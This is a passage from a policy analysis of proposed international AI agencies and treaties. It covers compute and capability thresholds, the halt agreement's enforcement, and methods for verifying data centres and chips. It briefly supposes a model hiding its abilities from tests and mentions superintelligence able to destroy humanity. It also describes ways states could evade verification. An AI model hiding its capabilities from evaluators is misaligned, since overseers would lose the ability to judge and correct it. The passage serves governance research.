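After reviewing the other designs, Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let frontier development continue unless national AI safety institutes found it too dangerous. The institutes would set a compute threshold, revise it as needed, and test models above it at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it could work only if the United States and China joined.

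Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security, risk management and safety culture. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing each one used. Inspectors could make routine visits or follow up a suspicion. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out these inspections to reduce mistrust between states. Member states would have to enforce the rules, including any pause. The proposal does not specify a penalty for a state that refuses.

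The rule for pausing is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But they also write that development stops if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which leaves the institutes to show the danger. Many cases could fall between these two standards, with some worrying results but no proof either way.

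That gap matters because the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti recommends tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be persuasive, but it could take longer than the time between one frontier model and the next.

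The members would also have to trust and recognise each other's results, because an institute may, for security reasons, get deep access only to models developed in its own country. The American institute would then judge American companies on China's behalf, and vice versa. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though they cite research identifying five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

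### A halt run by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published the most detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission intends to build superintelligence.

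The agreement bans "any training run exceeding the Strict Threshold", which is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as in Miotti's treaty. Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. Runs of up to 10²² FLOP need no permission. For anything between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:

- The member state reports the run in advance and supplies all the training code and data.
- American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing, and either can refuse.
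- The developer uses only methods on an approved list.
- The agreement's technical body can monitor the run, ask for copies of the model and order a pause.

Unlike Miotti's treaty, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let existing models stay in use, and its technical body could exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical tools. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. They instead limited training compute to a level at which models built with 2025 algorithms did not seem dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit.

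The limit on hardware is stricter still. Members would have to keep every group of chips with computing capacity or memory "greater than 16 H100-equivalents" in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Hardly any individual owns that many, and a group of 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if they worked together over a fast network.

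Members would have 120 days to find and register these groups of chips. Owners could keep their chips, though those with small groups might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would check continuously that the chips were not training forbidden models. If the technical body could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if nobody could track its output.

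Scher and colleagues admit that small groups of chips would be hard to find. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. The treaty limit is well below the size they are confident could be detected, and enforcing it against the smallest groups would rely on sales records, local police and informants.

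### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. It would appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, who would run the daily work, and either country could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. An earlier or alternative version is also online. Its *Article II* calls the text a treaty and makes a body called the ISIA responsible for authorising AI development.

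Other countries would take on the same duties with much less say. They could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it, so the United States and China could change every other member's obligations without their consent. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as quick and realistic, and leave room for more members. A country such as India or France might still refuse to sign an agreement that two countries could rewrite.

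A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. If the council agrees that there was a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The council must also agree before inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Each country would have its own intelligence service, as well as inspectors at the other's declared sites. But if one found what looked like a secret data centre and the other refused to open it, the treaty would offer few options short of sanctions or force.

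The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might relax it once alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what people intend, had succeeded for years and experts agreed that the methods worked. The articles don't include those conditions, which appear only in the commentary, so in practice the restrictions would last until the US and Chinese governments both wanted to lift them. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment.

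### Limits on research

Better algorithms would gradually undermine this compute limit, as they would MAGIC's. Scher and colleagues point out that a single discovery can equal years of ordinary progress. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

The agreement therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification of compliance with this Agreement". The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to train them across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members would have to stop people from doing, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

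To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would protect informants and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They point out that since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. They acknowledge that no court has settled whether this is constitutional, and a ban on publishing ideas about software would affect far more people.

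Monitoring researchers also works less well once AI does the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not clearly bring superintelligence much closer, so the agreement concentrates on training. They warned that monitoring would become harder if models improved before the agreement took effect. A member could stop all large training runs but leave thousands of copies of an existing model working on better algorithms. The research ban forbids this, but interviews with human staff might not reveal it.

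### States outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out of the treaty. Those countries could still rent computing from members, under the same monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that members need not themselves enforce the ban on outsiders, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others.

Those measures extend to military attack. If a member has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it must usually try sanctions and the UN Security Council first. The attacker must publish its reasons, avoid harm to civilians where practical, and stop when the threat is over. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The council reviews the attack afterwards.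 The other members, including the target if it is a member, agree not to retaliate against a measured attack.

A state that hasn't signed the treaty has made no such promise, and the treaty cannot take away its rights. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, which a training run is not. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These show that states do attack programmes they fear, but not that the attacks were lawful or that anyone would dare to do the same to a country with nuclear weapons.

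### Calls that leave the institution open

Some campaigners ask for limits without saying who should enforce them. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent figures backed it, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

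The call does not list the red lines or propose an agency. This made it easier for people with different priorities to sign, but left governments to work out most of the details. As of early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, they had not reached the proposed agreement.

A month after Ressa's announcement, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to put the statement into practice, but the signatories did not endorse air strikes or a ban on research by signing it.

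On 28 September 2026, a week after heads of government published the Call for Control, Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, responded with a narrower demand. The institute titled his statement "We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors. The leaders had asked UN members to explore creating a new agency, but governments could pressure companies without waiting for one.

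A limit of this kind would address the gap that automated research leaves in a compute cap, but it would be harder to define. Software can count FLOP, whereas there is no agreed measure of how much of a model's development another model did. An engineer who accepts a model's suggestions is already partly automating the work.

### Would a weaker agency act too late?

Supporters of a halt argue that an agency that waits for proof of danger will get it too late. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that once one exists, someone must control every computer that can run it, which is much more intrusive than controlling training. They add that chips spread further each year and that governments may start to build secret data centres. They think a halt in the United States alone would gain about six months before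 a Chinese company caught up, and a halt in both countries without global enforcement perhaps two years.

This is a good argument against an agency that tests only finished models, or one whose members would start to discuss its powers after a disaster. It is less persuasive against the conditional treaty, under which institutes would test models during training. The choice between that treaty and a limit set in advance depends on how much warning the tests give. A pause could come in time if abilities grow gradually, but only a limit set in advance would help if a model can become dangerous between tests or hide its abilities.

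The case for a halt also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify one, and note that regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, and all of them were guessing about something that has never happened, whereas engineers who estimate the risk of a reactor accident can use failure records.

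Scher and colleagues accept that under a halt the world would also lose useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. The conditional treaty would avoid most of these losses as long as the institutes found nothing alarming.

### Are these powers attainable, or safe?

Many critics think the treaties are unachievable. Scholefield and colleagues report that several researchers consider a treaty impossible in the near future because of rivalry between the great powers, their different approaches to AI and slow ratification. These researchers would instead strengthen existing bodies and non-binding agreements. The Institute for Law & AI says the United States has been moving away from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

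Supporters concede much of this. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist, but hope that leaders will want a treaty text ready if they become alarmed. That is a reasonable defence of drafting a treaty now, but verification also takes time to prepare. In their July 2026 letter on pacing AI research, AI company employees say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A government that signed a halt in a crisis might have no way to verify it.

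One compromise is a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and add binding protocols later, as they did on climate change. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend listing the protocols at the start and setting dates to negotiate them. This would make it harder for states to agree to the broad aims and never add protocols, though the negotiations could still fail.

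Other critics would object even if the powers were attainable, because an agency that tracks researchers, approves computer code and can order chips to be switched off could help a government suppress its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten, might hold unrivalled power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance without having avoided anything. The commentary recommends safeguards such as transparency and narrow legal powers, but the articles leave most of them to each state.

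War is the more immediate danger. A country that expects a strike on its data centres may hide, bury or defend them, any of which would look like evidence of a secret project. Scher and colleagues made the military clause explicit because they think clear threats deter better than vague ones. Deterrence also requires both sides to agree on what a data centre is doing, and two governments could easily disagree about whether a large one was running old models or training a new one.

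Some supporters of a halt might find the agreement too weak because it lets existing chips keep working, so a country that broke away could quickly start a large training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that if members dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling them to preserve the benefits of current AI, trusting that inspectors would notice a violation and that governments would act on it.

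The proposal also includes a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, limited disclosures about chips and research on verification. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information about data centres each year, and give notice of large training runs. Most advocates of weaker agencies could support these steps but disagree with the next, in which the two countries would negotiate a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP and their companies would have to stop building better models.

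## Mandates and triggers compared

Four of the proposals use a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP but attach different rules to it. Under the 2023 IAIO, a developer might need a licence for a training run above it. MAGIC's members would let only their own laboratory exceed it. Miotti's treaty and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above it. Because a threshold's effect depends on the powers that go with it, the table compares both for eleven designs.

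| Design | Mandate | Trigger | Who is bound | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 IAIO (Erdélyi and Goldsmith) | Help governments agree on AI policy | None | No one | Issue non-binding recommendations |
| "IAEA for superintelligence" (OpenAI, 2023) | Inspect and test the most powerful systems | Capability or computing resources, no figure | Any project above the threshold | Restrict deployment |
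| 2023 IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | Certify states' rules for civilian AI | A failed audit; national licences from, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP | States, and civilian developers through them | Withhold a certificate, so that members restrict trade |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023) | Build AGI in one joint laboratory | 10²⁴ FLOP | Member states and their cloud companies | Sole right to train larger models |
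| Compute cap treaty (Miotti, 2023) | Cap training, and later verify the cap | 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban, 10²¹ for safeguards | Member states, including their armed forces | Change the thresholds or lift the ban |
| International AI Agency (Belfield, 2024) | Set standards, monitor and eventually inspect | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | States, and developers through them | Find a state below standard, so that it loses chip imports |
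| Possible later institution (UN advisory body, 2024) | Monitor, verify and enforce | Risks that become "more serious, and more concentrated" | Not specified | Enforcement, not specified |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) | Test models during development | A compute threshold, no figure, then a finding of unacceptable risk | States, and developers through them | Require states to pause a model |
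| Halt agreement (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | Prevent superintelligence | 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban, 10²² for approval, more than 16 H100-equivalents for monitoring | Member states; outsiders face enforcement | Members may attack a superintelligence project |
| International AGI project (Forethought, 2026) | Build AGI jointly | 10²⁷ FLOP | Members; outsiders that refuse the limit lose trade | Refuse permission to train larger models |
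| Call for Control (2026) | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Capability thresholds, not defined | Not specified | Call governments together |

Six of the eleven designs, all written by researchers or campaigners, include a figure for training compute. The two official texts, the UN advisory body's report and the Call for Control, do not.

The designs with the harshest consequences also tend to have the most exact triggers. A government that could lose its chip imports, or have a data centre bombed, will want to know exactly what is banned. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for dispute than a ban on "large" tests would. An agency that can only call a meeting can use a vaguer trigger.

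Few of these agencies could use their strongest power alone. The 2023 IAIO could withhold a certificate, but its members would have to restrict the trade. Belfield's agency would rely on the countries that make chips, and under the halt agreement, members would carry out any attack. These agencies would be much weaker than their mandates suggest if their main members lost interest.

International proposals mostly set lower thresholds than national laws do. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation at between 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti's treaty, and 10²⁵, in a plan from the campaign group PauseAI. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk". An American executive order of 2023 and a Californian bill of 2024 used 10²⁶, but neither is in force. The thresholds differ partly because the EU imposes duties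 on developers above its threshold, whereas several of the treaties would ban training above theirs.

### Three kinds of trigger

A *compute trigger* depends on how much computation goes into training a model. Regulators can apply it before training starts and check it by counting chips. It covers every very large training run, including harmless ones, but misses dangerous models that needed little computation to train.

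A *capability trigger* depends on what a model can do in tests. It covers dangerous models of any size and exempts large models that are harmless. But it misses models that nobody tests and dangerous abilities that the tests don't measure. It also comes too late if a model does harm before anyone tests it.

The third possible trigger is an *event or expert finding*, such as an AI system breaking into a company's network or a scientific panel judging that the risks have become too high. This kind of trigger can cover dangers that nobody had thought to measure. However, an event trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and governments can dispute an expert finding they dislike. The UN advisory body's condition for a stronger institution is open to the same kind of dispute, since nobody has the job of deciding whether the risks have become serious enough.

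No design in the table has a particular kind of incident automatically trigger an agency's powers. Scholefield and colleagues want governments to require companies to report harm from AI, because they think people may respond only to evidence of actual harm. Such reports would be necessary for any event trigger, since a company might otherwise hide an incident.

An agency can use more than one trigger. Under the conditional treaty, training compute determines which models the national institutes test, and the institutes' findings determine whether development pauses. The second trigger reduces the harm done when the compute threshold captures a harmless model, because the model must be tested but its development can continue. However, a dangerous model below the threshold still goes untested.

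### What the compute limits mean in practice

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak FLOP/s, the utilisation rate and the training time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is below 100 per cent because chips spend some time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues call 50 per cent realistic but optimistic, so 40 per cent is a fair assumption.

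With 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach the various thresholds in these times:

- 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti's safeguards): about 4 minutes
- 10²² FLOP (approval under the halt agreement): about 42 minutes
- 10²⁴ FLOP (the bans, and MAGIC's limit): about 3 days
- 10²⁵ FLOP (the EU's AI Act): about 29 days
- 10²⁶ FLOP (Belfield's agency): about 290 days
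- 10²⁷ FLOP (Forethought's project): nearly 8 years

A company with ten times as many chips (100,000) could reach the thresholds in a tenth of the time, or 29 days for Belfield's and 290 for Forethought's.

Miotti's safeguards would apply at 10²¹ FLOP, at the low end of the proposed thresholds. One good chip can perform that much computation in 29 days, so the safeguards would cover even a small university group, and probably far more projects than an agency could examine.

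A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves very little time to react. The halt agreement gives a member five days to explain itself if another member suspects it of cheating, but 10,000 chips could cross the limit in three days. This is a good reason to have inspectors at declared sites before training starts, as the agreement requires.

Undeclared sites are harder to monitor. The agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, which would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. Both are too slow to be much use to someone trying to evade the agreement.

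A secret group of 160 chips, costing about $5 million at 2025 prices, could reach Scher and colleagues' compute limit in six months. A thousand chips could reach it in 29 days, and they are unsure whether intelligence services could find a group of that size. One such violation might not be dangerous, because they set the limit below the level that worried them in 2025, but the thousand chips could reach ten times the limit in under ten months.

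### How many models cross the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, counted 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP through mid-2025. Only two, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had passed 10²⁵.

In mid-2025, Belfield's threshold covered only the very largest models, as he intended, while the EU's covered dozens. The treaties that cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP would have prohibited training any of the 33 models.

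The number of models above these compute thresholds is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be about 60 if investment in training levelled off and could exceed 500 if it boomed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. An agency with a fixed threshold would need a bigger staff every year, and a growing share of the models it examined would be well behind the frontier.

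Even the existing counts are uncertain, because many developers do not publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI estimates some figures from a model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It thought the figure for Claude Opus 4 was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had crossed Belfield's threshold. An agency would need the developer's records and a way to check them.

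### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer in late 2026 could use less than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁶ in September 2024, when Belfield proposed his threshold. With 10,000 chips, training the model would take less than a month instead of 290 days.

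The limit on unmonitored chips has the same problem. The halt agreement's limit of 16 would have to fall to five after one year and to one after two to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An agency that wants to cover only the few largest models must raise its threshold at about that rate, as Belfield would do more gradually. An agency that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability must instead cut its threshold to a third each year, as the MAGIC proposal intends. Two thresholds that started equal would differ by a factor of about 225 after two years, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

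Compute is an unreliable guide to capability, even among models of the same age. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

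Developers also improve models after the main training run, often by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software reinforces what works. DeepSeek used this method to turn its V3 model into R1, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering. Scher and colleagues give figures of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ in total for R1, so a fairly small addition produced a considerably more capable model. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether a threshold should count this later training.

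The halt agreement counts later training of existing models and limits it to 10²³ FLOP, which a data centre with 10,000 chips would reach in seven hours. But the agreement's definitions leave unclear whether compute from several runs on the same model is added together, so a developer might try ten runs that each stay just below the limit.

*Distillation* is another way to add ability with little compute. A developer has a large model answer many questions and then trains a smaller model on the answers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per internal number in the model for each word or part of a word in the training text. Training a model with 30 billion internal numbers on a billion words of answers would therefore take about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²² FLOP that needs approval under the halt agreement. Sixteen chips could do it in about eight hours. The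 small model would usually be worse than the large one, but much better than one would expect from its own training compute.

Finally, a model can do more if it uses more computing power while it works. A user can let it reason for longer or run many copies at once, and neither adds to its training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. It had reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If agents like these speed up AI research, more capable models could arrive sooner without any training run crossing a threshold.

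Revising thresholds often would help with some of this. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's recommendation to revise them as often as every couple of months. Under Miotti's treaty, members might meet only once a year, and by then a threshold could be off by a factor of three. Delegating revisions to experts is faster, but governments would then be agreeing to a limit that others could tighten. Revision also doesn't address heavy use of existing models, which would need a separate rule on how much computing power a model may use when it runs.

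### What a capability threshold needs

A capability threshold avoids many of these problems because it applies regardless of how a model gained a dangerous ability. But it cannot work without an agreed test, access to the model, and someone with the authority to declare that the model has crossed the threshold.

The test must specify the ability it measures, the score that crosses the threshold, and the testing conditions. Scholefield and colleagues point out that rewording a question can significantly change a model's results. The amount of computing power matters too, since a model that fails a task in a minute might succeed in a day. Without a rule on this, a developer could stay below the threshold by giving its model too little time. Governments would also have to replace tests that became too easy, which Hassabis suggested his American standards body might do every quarter. A large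 group of states is unlikely to negotiate a new test every three months, so they would probably have to leave the choice to technical staff.

The test must be more accurate when a positive result has more serious consequences. A false alarm under the Call for Control would lead governments to hold an unnecessary meeting. Under a treaty that stopped development, it could cost a company billions of dollars, and the company's government would probably challenge the result.

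Testers with *black-box* access use the model as a customer would and see only its answers, while those with *white-box* access can also examine its internal workings and train it further, which may reveal abilities that its normal answers do not. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Merlin Stein and others that private auditors handle routine black-box tests and public bodies with security clearance deal with the most serious risks. The timing of access also matters because, if developers have to submit only models they plan to release, an agency could miss a more capable one that a company keeps for its own research.

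The Call for Control does not give the proposed institution a right to demand access or see results, so the institution could learn that a model had crossed a threshold only if a company or government chose to tell it.

The power to declare that a model has crossed the threshold is the most political of the three requirements. The developer will usually know first but has the most to lose from a declaration. A national institute may be reluctant to act against one of its country's leading companies. If an international council decides by consensus, as under the halt agreement, any government on it can block a declaration to protect its own developers.

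Another agency could avoid this by adapting the halt agreement's 30-day rule for emergency changes to its compute thresholds. The agency's head could declare a capability threshold crossed, and the declaration would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A single government could not stop the first response, but it could still end that response a month later by blocking approval. If the only consequence were a meeting, as in the Call for Control, the agency could go further and let any member's testing institute call one.

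## Technical evidence on whether an agency could detect and test frontier AI

Most of these designs assume that dangerous AI can come only from large computing sites with few owners, that outsiders can check what the chips there are doing, and that tests reveal whether a model is dangerous. The first assumption has the strongest evidence, but that evidence covers only the training of new frontier models.

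### Large sites, and the models that leave them

Frontier training takes place at very large sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site of that size would be hard to hide. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and China together control about nine tenths of the world's AI computing capacity.

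Smaller sites are easier to hide, and the supply of chips for them is growing. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. One per cent of that is 15,000 to 20,000 chips. Intelligence services could probably find that many chips in a single data centre, judging by what Scher and colleagues wrote, but might miss them if the owner split them into groups of a few hundred.

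Large sites also matter much less once a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Estimates of how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the tests:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmark scores that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on 3 December.
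- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability.
- In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data.

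Developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen, so the shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Even a ten-month lag is short for an international agency. A full FATF evaluation takes up to 18 months. If the agency withheld a dangerous closed model from the public for an assessment of that length, and open-weight developers stayed four to seven months behind, people could download a similar model about a year before the assessment ended.

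That model might also have no working safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks in one evaluation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its successor, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, that governments can no longer keep such abilities out of the wrong hands.

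That seems right for abilities that open-weight models already have. For future abilities, an agency could still act before developers published the weights, but it would need authority over those developers. Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese, so the agency of US allies that Belfield expects would not cover them. An agency that included China could act on each model only before its release.

Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest that governments use verification to monitor frontier AI, so that defenders can understand and use new capabilities before everyone has them. If a capability took six months to spread, defenders would have that time to repair software or prepare for biological threats, provided the agency learned of the capability promptly.

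The lag also understates how long a leading country could pause without losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) mathematically models a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the model, the follower slows down as it catches up because it has less to learn, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its original lead.

### Finding a hidden data centre

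*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. Governments can use five without the suspected country's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and reports of suspicious payments. The country has to allow the next three, which are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, tracking chips' locations and having chips report forbidden uses, require manufacturers to build these features into the chips.

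Most of the methods that need no permission are well established. The IAEA uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. Whistleblowers can be very effective when the reward is large. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards.

But each method has a weakness. Chips give off heat that infrared cameras can detect, but a government could build a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake. It could also put the data centre inside a power station, where its electricity use would attract less attention. A country that made its own chips would leave few customs records, and a small, secretive team would have few potential whistleblowers.

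A satellite image could reveal a data centre but not which model its chips are training. Wasil and colleagues think that even an inspector inside the data centre would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, break verification into four checks. An inspector must establish that the chips did the work their owner declared, that this work followed the rules, that the chips did no other large job in secret, and that the owner has no hidden chips elsewhere. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, the real chance of detection is about 30 per cent.

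Baker and colleagues identify six approaches that could each cover all four checks. The table separates what existed when they wrote, in July 2025, from what they thought was missing.

| Approach | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Early commercial versions and a small trial | Designs that would withstand a government that controls the chips |
| Taps on data passing between chips | Proposals | Suitable devices, and software to analyse the data |
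| Power meters and other sensors | Proposals, and research on rerunning parts of a training run | A precise way to work out computing from the readings, and to detect faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Working programmes in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a few loyal accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Long use in other fields | A reliable way to recognise lies |
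| National intelligence | Existing agencies | Evidence that other countries could check |

An inspector would learn the most from the chips' security features. With confidential computing, a developer and an inspector agree on a testing program, and the chip runs it on encrypted data. The inspector might learn only whether the model passed, and the developer could not alter the result. AISI has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology, and the trial shows that the method can work when the parties cooperate.

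A government trying to cheat is a much harder case, since it physically controls the chips and may also control the factory. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides could inspect the designs and fit the devices to existing chips. Sensors would estimate how much work the chips had done, and a trusted computer would rerun random parts of the declared training to check whether the results roughly matched. If the chips had done much more work than the declared jobs needed, the owner would have to explain it. But the measurements would be imprecise, and millions of chips might each need a device. Baker and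 colleagues think the method would suit the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of hidden computing matters less.

Until the devices exist, inspectors would rely mainly on people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential informants. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people would be in a position to report such a project.

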